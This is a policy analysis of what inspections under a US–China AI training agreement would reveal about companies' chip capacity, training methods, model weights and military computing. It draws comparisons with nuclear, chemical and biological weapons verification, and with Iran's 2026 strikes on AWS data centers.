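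Later evidence about the IAEA is more mixed, though it has little to do with trade secrets. In 2012 hackers published scientists' contact details taken from an old agency server. In September 2026 Iran claimed that confidentiality breaches at the agency had exposed information that others used to sabotage Iranian nuclear sites, according to IRNA's *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026). IRNA is Iran's state news agency, and Iran was in a bitter dispute with the IAEA, so the claim needs independent support. If true, such breaches would be much more serious than the loss of a manufacturing method.

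The OPCW has had leaks. In 2019, internal documents from its investigation of a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public. An inquiry concluded the next year that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. They disagreed with the official findings and were apparently not trying to sell anything.

Hacking is another way to get confidential information. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers whom it accused of trying to hack into the OPCW's network from a car parked near its headquarters. In March 2026 the organization told its members that it had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since October, along with one advanced malware campaign. It warned that a successful attack of that type could expose confidential information. Because the OPCW holds declarations from plants around the world, a single breach could reveal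 more than many inspectors could remember.

None of these episodes is a confirmed case of an inspector passing a chemical or nuclear company's manufacturing secrets to a competitor. A company that noticed such a leak might keep it quiet, but if industrial espionage by inspectors were common, some evidence should have come out after so many years and visits.

### Why a similar plan failed for biology

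The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no legally binding inspection system. Its members tried to add one, and the United States helped for years. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States joined an annual exchange of information in 1986, took part in a study of possible verification measures and supported the start of formal negotiations in 1995. By 2001 the negotiators had a 218-page draft protocol that provided for declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations.

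On July 25, 2001, the United States rejected the proposed Biological Weapons Protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that no change to the text would fix it (U.S. State Department, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

One of Mahley's reasons was the risk to trade secrets. He argued that a biotechnology plant's total capacity can reveal its market and likely profit, and that even the arrangement of ordinary equipment may be what makes it efficient. A company would therefore have to use the draft's protections all the time and still could not be sure what an inspector might infer. Using them might also look suspicious. If a competitor or hostile government made a false accusation, the company would have to choose between protecting its reputation and protecting its secrets.

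The objection had some merit, but the United States had accepted inspections of chemical companies, which had faced much the same problem. Mahley replied that chemical inspections worked better. Few plants make the ingredients for chemical weapons, and their equipment is recognizable because the substances are toxic and corrosive. The United States had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant biological sites. These kept changing, and almost any that was large enough could do weapons work.

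If a country had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 500 of them and received 25 visits a year, a declared site would have a 5 percent chance of a visit each year. An undeclared site would have no chance of one unless someone asked for an investigation. Mahley added that most visits would go to countries with large biotechnology industries, and that these countries were among the least likely to be making weapons secretly.

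Mahley's argument that inspections would be ineffective is stronger than the one about trade secrets because it would apply even if companies had nothing to hide. He said American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even these would not produce reliable information. But the draft was weak partly because governments had demanded protection for their own activities. He acknowledged that it included several American demands on biodefense, so the United States had helped to limit the inspections that it then complained would achieve little.

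Biodefense, or research on protecting people against biological attack, raised a more serious secrecy problem than commerce did. Mahley said the United States had the largest biodefense program of any country in the talks. Full declarations would show an enemy what the defenders were working on and perhaps what they could not stop, but narrower ones would let a cheating country hide weapons research at sites it did not have to declare. Some of the American work was also politically awkward. That September, reports revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how it worked.

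The dispute over export controls was the weakest of the American reasons. Some countries wanted to abolish the US and allied restrictions on sales of dangerous biological materials and equipment, but the draft protocol did not include that demand. The US Congress's audit office later found that the draft would not have weakened those controls, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Won't Harm Export Controls, GAO Says* (2003).

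Not all American experts agreed with the decision. Two weeks earlier, James Leonard, a former arms control negotiator, had testified at the same congressional hearing as Mahley. Leonard thought that the protocol was clearly imperfect but that completing it would still make the United States safer (Mahley 2001, in *The Biological Weapons Convention*).

The reaction abroad also makes it unlikely that trade secrets decided the matter. Rissanen reports in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* that the European Union and Australia were among those that expressed disappointment, but European drug and biotechnology companies also had valuable processes to protect. The United States differed from these governments more in the size of its biodefense program and its doubts that inspections could catch violators than in having trade secrets to protect.

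## What would an inspection reveal about AI companies and their research?

Mahley's complaint that a plant's capacity can reveal its market and likely profit applies to data centers too. Unlike a chemical plant, an AI data center also holds a product made entirely of information. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists the valuable things inside as specialized chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights. A thief would have to physically remove the chips but could copy the rest.

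How much a disclosure hurts a company depends on what it reveals. Economic data, such as how many chips a company has and how busy they are, help competitors plan and set prices. A rival can reuse training methods on every model it builds. A model's weights are the finished product, and a copy works as well as the original.

The reference agreement's joint secretariat would probably have Chinese and American staff reading logs from each other's companies. A competing company would benefit only if an inspector passed the information on. Decades of chemical and nuclear inspections produced no confirmed case of an inspector leaking a company's manufacturing secrets, but the same may not be true of AI inspections. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes both governments as fighting for supremacy in AI, so an inspector's own government might itself ask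 for the secrets.

### From the address to the weights

There are no real inspections to learn from, so estimates of what the six steps of access would expose are based on the proposed procedures and on how AI companies train and run their models.

| Step | What a rival could learn | Main kind of secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Location | The size of each site and any planned expansion | Economic data |
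| 2. Chip count | Total capacity, chip types, shortages of chips or power | Economic data |
| 3. Power and use totals | Demand, customers, costs, outages, timing of large training runs | Economic data |
| 4. Network traffic | Model size, how engineers divide the work, the split between training and inference; users' data if the taps record content | Methods |
| 5. Workload checks | Model design, training settings, training data, saved versions of the weights | Methods and weights |
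| 6. Code and weights | The complete training program and the finished model | Methods and weights |

Harack and colleagues note that states can already use satellites and intelligence to learn the general scale and pattern of each other's investments in compute and power. A declaration would add exact figures and, if it covered sites under construction, the company's plans for the next few years.

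The chip count would show what is holding a company back. A hall of empty racks suggests that it cannot get enough chips, while chips waiting in boxes beside an unfinished substation suggest that it is short of power. Companies normally keep such problems to themselves. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* describes leaked remarks to investors by Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. By his account, a frontier training run would take 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, and the manufacturer had only 16,000 to offer him. An inspector who counted DeepSeek's chips could have learned the 16,000 figure without a leak.

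Power readings and hours of use would reveal demand for a company's services. A data center that serves the public is busiest when its users are awake, and a steady rise in use from month to month means demand is growing. A competitor who saw the readings could learn this before the company announced its revenue. Daley adds that patterns of outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing is.

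Inspectors might also need to know who used the chips and for what. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a registry of chip activities that a data center would use to show that it had too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation. At a cloud company's site, the registry could reveal which customers rent chips, how long they rent them, and which are expanding.

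The share of a chip's top speed that a company reaches in practice is a trade secret, much like yield at a chemical plant. A training run that takes 90 days at 40 percent would take 72 days at 50 percent, so the more efficient company would use a fifth fewer chip-hours on the same model. The verifier would have a legitimate reason to ask about this number, because compute accounting, the method Baker and colleagues propose, requires an estimate of how fast a declared job should run.

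Inspectors who measured network traffic could learn details of a company's research, such as the size of a model. Chips that train a model together repeatedly exchange their proposed adjustments to its weights. If one complete set of adjustments totals 3.2 terabytes and each adjustment takes up two bytes, the model has about 1.6 trillion weights. Engineers can reduce this traffic, so a real estimate would be rougher. Encryption would hide the content of the messages, but their volume and timing would still offer clues to how the engineers had divided the model among the chips.

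Even the split between training and inference at an AI company would be new information. According to Brookings, reliable figures on this split over time are hard to find. The International Energy Agency thinks energy use has shifted decisively to inference, while the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear. If an inspection revealed that a leading company had moved most of its chips from training to another kind of research, its rivals would learn which approach it considered most promising.

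Some versions of the network check would record the content of the traffic as well as its volume. Baker and colleagues outline an analysis that would use the data passing between chips, including the small programs the chips run, to confirm that a cluster ran only what the host declared. Such a recording could contain much of what an engineer would need to reconstruct the training method.

Inspections could expose users' data even though the reference agreement covers only training. A host could cheat by disguising a training run as ordinary service to customers, so inspectors would want to check the halls that the host says are serving customers. The chips there hold people's questions and companies' documents in memory while they work. One design that Scher and Thiergart discuss would attach a secure processor that saves snapshots of a chip's memory, and a snapshot could include a patient's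 medical question or a law firm's draft contract.

A workload check would put nearly all the sensitive information about a model on one machine. While the verifier re-runs a segment of training, the shared machine holds the model's design, its training settings, part of its data and a full set of weights. If those weights were saved near the end of the run, that version may be almost as capable as the finished model.

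An inspector with full access to code and weights would have little left to learn except what the staff know. Baker and colleagues suggest interviewing employees as a separate way to detect violations. In an interview, an engineer who explains why a training run stopped early may have to mention the new technique that failed.

The less intrusive steps may not be enough for inspectors. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell one kind of work from another by measuring power consumption if a determined government was trying to fool the sensors. Temporary access to the code would make this easier, because inspectors could learn what each kind of job normally looks like. A company that agreed to a power meter might therefore later be asked for its code.

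### What a 90-day log would give away

Suppose that inspectors obtain a log showing that 100,000 chips were busy for 90 days. The arithmetic is:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 216 million chip-hours

216 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 40 percent ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

The inspectors would know the top speed from the type of chip, but the 40 percent is an assumption. At 30 percent the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁶, and at 50 percent it would be 3.9 × 10²⁶. Many chips also run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers, which could double the result.

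The cost of the run is the easiest thing for a rival to work out. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, 216 million chip-hours would cost about $430 million to $650 million, though a company that owns its chips may pay less. This estimate excludes salaries, data and earlier experiments, but it is good enough for a competitor to decide whether it can afford to match the run.

The size of the model is harder to infer. A common rule of thumb is:

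training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, typically a little shorter than a word. If the company used 20 training tokens per weight, a ratio familiar from published research, the model would have 1.6 trillion weights and would have been trained on 32 trillion tokens. At 100 tokens per weight, the same compute would produce a model with 720 billion weights, trained on 72 trillion tokens.

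Many recent models also use only some of their weights for each token, and the rule counts only the ones used. Epoch AI lists a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion at a time. If the company in the example used a similar design, its model could be more than ten times the rule's estimate. An inspector couldn't distinguish these possibilities from the log alone, but might be able to with the network traffic.

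A rival could try to guess the release date by comparing the log with earlier ones. If the company released its last two models five and six months after a similar block of activity ended, it might release the next one after a similar gap. Daley warns that analysts could combine even narrow compliance data with power use, satellite images, hiring and publications to work out when a company is developing new models. But two earlier releases are limited evidence, and a company may hold back a finished model for testing or abandon a failed one.

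An inspector would learn little from the log about how good the model is. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from the company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, more than seven times its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. Yet Grok 4 scores 147 on Epoch's index of model capabilities and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch labels both compute estimates speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap.

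Two firmer estimates support the same conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 142. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released 11 months later, used less than a fifth of that compute and scores 148, so a rival that judged Moonshot by its chip log would have badly underestimated it. Better methods probably explain much of the drop in compute, although Moonshot may also have trained its model on answers from other companies' models.

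The log would be less useful to the inspectors than to a competitor. A cluster of this size can perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. If the agreement set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, the 90-day total could represent one very large run, 30 runs that each barely crossed the threshold, or thousands of small jobs that all stayed below it. The company would have revealed its costs and its pace of work without showing whether it had declared everything it should. To check that, the inspectors would need to know how the chip-hours were divided among jobs, which is more sensitive than the total.

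### Why methods and weights are different

The description of a training method can be short enough to memorize. The method might be to show the model a certain kind of data near the end of training, or to change how the chips share their results. An inspector could remember such an idea and take it home even if the host searched every bag.

An idea that cut the compute in the example by 30 percent would save a company about 65 million chip-hours, or $130 million to $195 million at the assumed prices, every time it trained a model of that size. A company short of chips would gain the most, because a better method would let it do work that it could not otherwise get the hardware for. Records of failed runs are also useful, because a rival can learn from them what not to try.

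Harack and colleagues plan for pessimistic conditions, including the possibility that better methods will drastically increase what a given amount of compute can achieve. If that happens, methods will become more valuable relative to chips, and a treaty based only on counting chips or operations will need inspectors who understand the methods.

A model's weights are too numerous to memorize but easy to copy. If the model in the example has 1.6 trillion weights and each takes two bytes, the file is 3.2 terabytes, small enough for a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection would transfer it in about 43 minutes.

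Anyone who obtains the model file can use the model's capabilities. An American inspector who photographed a Soviet SS-25 missile would have had only a picture, and American engineers would still have had to design and build a missile. Even A. Q. Khan's stolen centrifuge designs were only the start of a long industrial project in Pakistan. The 3.2-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 40 H100 chips, so a thief could run a single copy with a tiny fraction of the 100,000 chips that trained it. Serving millions of customers would take many more, so a government might find the stolen model useful long before a company could sell it widely.

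The damage might also spread beyond the two countries. Transformer warns that releasing the weights of advanced models lets dangerous capabilities reach groups outside any government's control. Weights stolen through an inspection could have the same effect if the thief failed to secure them.

A thief who copies a model's weights can study its design and train it further, but can't fully work out how the company made it, because the file doesn't contain the data mixture, the failed attempts or much of the training procedure. A rival developing the next model would therefore gain more from stolen methods than from stolen weights, which would help it most with today's model.

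A host should worry about different inspection steps for research methods than for model weights. Methods may start to leak when inspectors record detailed traffic or interview engineers. To copy the weights, someone would usually have to break into the shared machine or smuggle out a device. That is less likely under close guard, but it would do much more harm at once.

### How quickly do the secrets go out of date?

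Nuclear weapon designs stay sensitive for a very long time. During New START inspections, the United States and Russia still kept warheads covered even when those types had been in service for decades. An AI model's weights probably lose most of their value far sooner, because other companies quickly build comparable models.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it stayed at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay at the top is about seven weeks. The median is calculated per model, so it also gets shorter when a company replaces its own leading model.

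Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a better guide to how long stolen weights would be worth having. Once a free model is as good as the stolen one, the thief gains little from having it. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open models lagged the best closed ones by an average of three months, and it estimates four months for the period since January 2026. A four-month lag can still matter, because the average gap in ability was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

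The lag is longer in some fields. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open model it tested in mid-2026 trailed by four to seven months at cyber tasks. Earlier models had trailed by six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months.

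On these figures, a Chinese company that stole the weights of the best American model would usually gain about four to seven months, and occasionally more than a year. This may be an underestimate, because developers can tune their models to public tests, which makes trailing models look closer to the leader than they are. Inspectors would also see models before the public does. If a company finishes training three months before release and its rivals catch up four months after release, a rival that stole the weights when training ended would gain seven months.

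Imitation also partly explains the short lags. If rivals catch up by copying a leader's answers, the lags reflect how quickly secrets leak under today's protections, and a company that guarded its secrets better might keep its lead longer. The lags will also get harder to interpret. MacCarthy reports that China is moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed, which would leave researchers with fewer strong open models to compare.

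A lead of a few months may still matter a great deal. Daley thinks a large enough lead in AI might bring a lasting and decisive advantage, in which case the leader would have no reason to accept monitoring. If so, a secret that stayed valuable for only six months might matter more than a missile design that stayed valuable for 30 years. The leader in AI has changed often, which is evidence against a lasting advantage so far, but that was while human researchers did most of the work.

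It is harder to tell how long a company's methods stay exclusive, because there is no good public measure. The indexes measure models, and two companies can reach the same score with different methods. Some ideas become common knowledge within months, while a company's skill at running 100,000 chips together may help it through several generations of models.

Economic data look less sensitive than weights but can stay useful for longer. In his leaked remarks, Liang said he expected Huawei's shortage of manufacturing capacity to last at least three years, according to Transformer. A rival that learned of DeepSeek's chip shortage could plan around it for most of that time, while several generations of models would be released and replaced.

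If inspectors had to wait six months to see a saved model, the company would have less to lose by showing it, because open models would have caught up with much of what it could do. Such a delay might work for checking old records, but it would not help when one side suspects that a large run is under way. The reference agreement is supposed to provide warning, and Daley points out that learning of a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model is too late for that.

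### What rivals can find out without inspectors

An inspection does harm only to the extent that rivals learn something new from it. The most intrusive step would therefore do much less harm to companies that publish their weights than to OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all published the weights of recent models. American companies already use such models heavily. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Companies that publish their weights would still want to protect their training data, methods and unreleased models.

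Public knowledge of training runs is similarly uneven. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V4 Pro took about 10²⁵ operations, and rates that estimate as likely to be right. It gives no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A log of chip-hours would therefore reveal more about the leading American companies than about several of their Chinese competitors.

Companies disclose some of their plans for compute and research. Transformer was able to estimate that OpenAI's automated research "intern" would use about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek has in total. This estimate gives competitors an idea of how heavily OpenAI plans to invest in automating its research. But companies choose what to announce and when, and their plans may change. An inspector's log would show what the chips actually did, including work on projects the company wanted to keep secret.

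Landlords and neighbors can also learn a good deal. Many companies rent space for their servers in colocation centers, where several tenants share electricity, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman say in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026) that colocation centers make up more than 90 percent of public data centers worldwide but only about a fifth of global computing capacity. A landlord who meters each tenant's power already has some of the information that inspectors would collect at the third step.

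American and Chinese companies may rent racks in the same building, particularly in Southeast Asia, where both are expanding and space is scarce. Shah and Feldman warn that a tenant or technician with regular access could plant a listening device nearby or replace a component with one that sends data elsewhere. Short-term contractors often swap servers, and flaws in shared software or management systems sometimes let one tenant see into another's servers. An escorted inspector who visits for a day would have fewer opportunities to spy than a contractor who comes every week.

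The warning is plausible, but Shah and Feldman only describe how such a theft could happen. They cite no confirmed case of an AI model stolen this way. Colocation also makes up a small share of total capacity, so most computing probably happens elsewhere, presumably in buildings that large companies control.

A shared building makes inspection harder even if no neighbor is spying, because the visit could expose other tenants. Landlords rarely publicize their tenants' names, so inspectors checking one tenant might learn who the others are, possibly including a military customer, and how much equipment they have. Those tenants might have no part in the declared run and no chance to prepare for the visit.

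In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a stricter rule on where companies could store model weights, including a requirement to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data. According to Shah and Feldman, the rule is now effectively dead. A company that already stores its weights next to other companies' equipment has a weaker case that an escorted inspection is an unacceptable risk.

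Imitators can copy from a model without entering the building, by sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the count does not show how much they gained. Anthropic also says that AI companies routinely distill their own models, and Fortune (2026) reported the accusation as part of a dispute over where theft ends and standard practice begins.

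AI models may be getting easier to imitate. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that a flaw in an OpenAI process let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another. These traces are the intermediate work a model produces before its answer, and an imitator can learn more from them than from the answer alone. Rivals can also study models through ordinary access. MacCarthy says that Chinese researchers commonly use American models through foreign intermediaries, although the American companies officially forbid it.

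Distillation still gives a rival less than the weights would, because it normally produces a weaker model than the one it imitates. As Transformer points out, nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of its newer Kimi K3 model's ability came from distillation and how much from the company's own ideas. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and judged that it was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out in June 2026, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A rival that obtained the weights of one of those models would close that gap at once.

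## What would an inspection reveal about military and intelligence work?

Several companies that train leading AI models also sell computing to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Inspectors checking a commercial training run could therefore enter a building that also runs military work. How often that would happen depends on how much military work uses commercial data centers and whether that work runs in separate buildings.

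### How much military work uses commercial computing?

The United States publishes more about its military and intelligence work in data centers than China does. Since December 2022, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and Oracle have competed for orders under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a military cloud program worth up to $9 billion. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had placed more than $3 billion of orders by the time it was planning a successor program. In June 2026 the Department of the Navy announced further orders with all four companies. The CIA buys from some of the same firms. It signed a $600 million cloud contract with Amazon in 2013 and chose five suppliers for a larger one in 2020.

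The Department of Defense (2024) wants the program to supply commercial cloud services at every level of classification, from headquarters to field units with unreliable connections. The department's published security rules require dedicated equipment for Secret data but let the least sensitive data share ordinary commercial servers. A department contract also lists unclassified and Secret services on separate order lines, though this is weaker evidence of separation because services billed separately could still run in the same building. An inspector in a commercial data hall would therefore be more likely to be near servers used for routine military administration than servers holding war plans.

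AI is a growing part of this business. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle would put AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* also reports that more than 1.3 million personnel had used its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months. In testimony to Congress about the department's AI programs, Stanley (2026) said the war against Iran was proving the power of AI in combat. He wanted to extend AI to more than three million users.

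Kahn (2026) concludes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the boundary between commercial cloud computing and military operations has largely vanished. This is more true of the companies than of their buildings, because work classified Secret runs on separate equipment.

Much of the detail is not public. Warren (2026), a US senator, complained in July that the Department of War had told Congress almost nothing about the eight agreements except that they allow any lawful use on classified systems. An official in charge of the cloud program did not disclose how many orders each military service had placed, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders*. The Department of War (2026) put some of its AI projects in a classified annex to its January strategy. The published documents do not show which buildings run classified work or how many AI chips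 it uses.

Evidence about China comes mostly from research papers, purchasing records and American accusations. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool they had built on Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets people download. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the armed forces and related bodies. Reuters could not verify this. That November the Financial Times reported on a White House memo accusing the Chinese company Alibaba of supporting military operations against American targets. Alibaba denied the accusation.

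The ChatBIT paper is the strongest of this evidence, but it describes an experiment. An army that downloads a model can run it on its own chips, so Chinese use of commercial models doesn't prove that military work runs in commercial data centers.

### What could inspectors learn?

Daley warns in War on the Rocks that monitors could learn which facilities support national-security work, how quickly a state can mobilize computing and where its bottlenecks are. They might also learn what the military is using the chips for. Monitors could learn some of this in the early steps of access.

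| What a rival could learn | What would give it away | Earliest likely step |
|---|---|---|
| Which sites serve the military | Guarded halls, staff rules, dedicated network links | 2. Chip count |
| How much computing the military could use in a crisis | Spare chips, past surges, rules on whose jobs stop first | 2. Chip count for the upper limit; 3. Use totals for the practical figure |
| What the military is working on | Users' questions, training data, specialized models | 4. Network traffic, if the taps record content |
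| Where the site is weak | Layout of power and cooling; software versions and network design | 2. Chip count for physical weaknesses; 4. Network traffic for digital ones |

The content of military work would be the most damaging of these to leak. The questions intelligence analysts ask a model reveal what their agency is trying to find out, and therefore what it doesn't know yet. If an agency had trained the model on classified reports, someone who obtained the weights might be able to recover parts of them. A workload check on that training run would also put some of the reports on the machine that both sides use.

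The reference agreement would rarely require inspectors to look at military or intelligence content. It covers large training runs, so inspectors would have no direct interest in an army's daily use of a finished model unless they suspected that this use was disguised training.

Physical weaknesses are harder to hide from inspectors who walk through the building. Satellite images can show how many chillers are on a roof, but not how many the site needs. An inspector might learn that a data center with 12 chillers needs 10 on a hot day, so losing three would force the operator to shut down some of the chips. The inspector might also notice that two supposedly independent power lines pass through the same switch room. Inspectors would find digital weaknesses later, for example when they examined the network before attaching their equipment. Outdated software that controls the cooling could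 let an attacker shut down the site without a physical attack.

### What timing and volume give away

Inspectors could identify a military customer and estimate its reserves without reading any of the content, using metadata such as when the work ran, how many chips it used and who was allowed near it.

Suppose a data center gives inspectors a log with code numbers in place of tenants' names. One tenant normally keeps 2,000 chips busy. On the morning a crisis begins, its use climbs to 12,000 chips in 40 minutes, while other tenants' jobs stop. An analyst would learn that this tenant can get at least 10,000 more chips in less than an hour, and that the operator gives it priority over other customers.

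A single surge during a military operation could come from a bank or a news company, but surges that coincide with several operations would be more revealing. Suppose each tenant's use jumps on one ordinary day in ten. The chance that a tenant's use would jump on the dates of two operations is 1 in 100, so in a building with 200 tenants, about two innocent ones would match by coincidence. For five operations, the chance falls to 1 in 100,000, and a coincidental match in the building becomes very unlikely. This assumes that innocent tenants don't react to military news. Banks and news companies do, so an analyst would want other evidence.

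Access rules could reveal which tenants do government work. A tenant whose technicians must all be American citizens, or whose hall has its own armed guards, is probably doing such work. The landlord might have to explain those rules to justify keeping inspectors out of the hall.

The military could hide its surges by keeping all 12,000 chips busy with fake work all the time. At a rental price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the extra 10,000 chips would cost about $175 million to $263 million a year. The fake work would also cause trouble under the agreement, because inspectors look for chip-hours that the host can't explain. The host would have to let them check it or appear to be hiding a training run.

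### How much could a country mobilize?

In a war, a government could use many more chips than its armed forces normally rent. The US Defense Production Act lets the President put defense orders ahead of civilian ones, and China's 2010 mobilization law lets the state requisition civilian property. The upper limit on a country's military computing is therefore close to its national total, which rivals can already estimate roughly from chip sales and satellite images.

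The armed forces could take over fewer chips in practice, because banks, hospitals and power companies need some of the same data centers. Moving military data and software onto commercial machines also takes time. Logs of how the chips are used would help a rival estimate both limits. If exercises showed that the armed forces could take over only 5 percent of a country's chips in the first week, a rival might conclude that it would have the advantage in a short war.

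A government might sometimes want its rival to know how much it could mobilize, because a large reserve can deter an attack, just as a large missile force can. But the government would want to choose what to show, and a complete log would also reveal a weak reserve.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel began their offensive against Iran on February 28, 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it. Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) cites AWS's statement about the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attacks shut down two of AWS's three UAE zones (groups of data centers). The Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the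 first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies.

In April, disruption to a second zone in Bahrain put AWS's whole operation there out of service, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. In September, AWS announced that it could not restore Bahrain or one of the UAE zones, The National reported in *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026). Most customers had moved to other regions by then, using backups or data they could still copy.

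According to Kahn, Iran's Fars news agency claimed Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. If the translation is right, Iran may not have known what the site was used for. AWS would not comment on the claim, and it is not publicly known whether the attacks interrupted any US military work.

Iran probably had economic motives as well. Before a later strike, its Revolutionary Guards threatened a list of American companies that included Apple, Tesla and Boeing, according to Republic World's *Amazon Bahrain Data Centres Damaged Following Recent Iranian Military Strikes*. Few Tesla buildings could have been running American intelligence software. In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, as TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main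 data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported. No independent source confirmed the claim, and AWS's Bahrain operation had already been out of service for months.

The damaged sites were general cloud data centers, but Iran also threatened one built for AI. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion complex under construction in Abu Dhabi. The location was not publicly known, but Iran had found it without an inspection. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed that the complex was near an air base that hosts US troops, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

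The UAE government had planned a single campus of 26 square kilometers, with Stargate UAE as its first phase. In response, the same report says, it will probably spread later phases across the country. It may also put some data centers underground and the most sensitive ones, including any the military uses, inside mountains. If other countries do the same, satellites will probably miss more data centers. A verifier would then need to visit more hidden sites, and those visits would reveal more.

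### Why declaring a missile base was different

The United States and the Soviet Union could tell each other where their missile bases were without revealing much, because satellites had already found most of them. Satellites can find large data centers too, so a list of addresses alone would add little. But a missile silo has only one use, whereas two neighboring data centers can look the same from above when only one of them serves the army. A rival could learn from an inspection which one to attack.

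A missile silo is also reinforced to survive a near miss, while most data centers are ordinary commercial buildings with exposed cooling units, transformers and generators. Brookings notes that losing such equipment can take a large cluster offline. In Bahrain, a drone did serious damage at a data center without hitting the building.

Data centers have one advantage over missile silos, because their work can be moved to another site, much as a mobile missile can leave its base. A military that keeps copies of its models and data in several places would lose capacity in an attack but might keep working. An inspection that revealed where all the copies were would therefore be a greater threat to it than one that identified a single site.

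### Should military computing be exempt?

An exemption for military computing would keep inspectors away from these secrets. It might not leave much unmonitored, because answering soldiers' questions with a trained model can take few chips. The Pentagon says only that GenAI.mil's users sent "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. If they sent 50 million in 150 days, and each prompt occupied an eight-chip server for 30 seconds, the average load would be about 930 chips. Real servers answer many prompts at once, which would lower the figure. Busy hours and AI agents would raise it, and classified work would require additional chips.

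The danger of an exemption depends on its size. The table assumes chips as fast as an H100, running at 40 percent of their top speed, and a reporting threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

| Exempt chips | Time to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 290 days |
| 10,000 | About 29 days |
| 100,000 | About 3 days |

A state with 1,000 exempt chips could still cheat, but slowly. With 100,000, it could secretly train a very large model, and the agreement would give little warning. The cap would have to limit the combined computing speed of all exempt sites, rather than the number of chips, because newer chips are faster.

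Checking the cap would require some access to the exempt sites. The host would also decide what counted as military. The companies that train the largest models already work for the Pentagon, so a government could hide a training run by hiring one of them to do it at an exempt site. Armed forces are among the most likely customers for a model that an agreement forbids.

Harack and colleagues design their verification methods assuming that treaties may have to cover even very sensitive uses of AI. They call this deliberately pessimistic, so they aren't predicting that governments would agree to such treaties. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons, which they expect to remain hard to verify even after five years of serious effort.

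Past treaties seldom exempted military sites as a group, because the weapons they limited were usually kept there. American and Soviet inspectors entered working missile bases, and a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can go to a military site as well as a factory. Governments protected their secrets by limiting what inspectors could do on the base.

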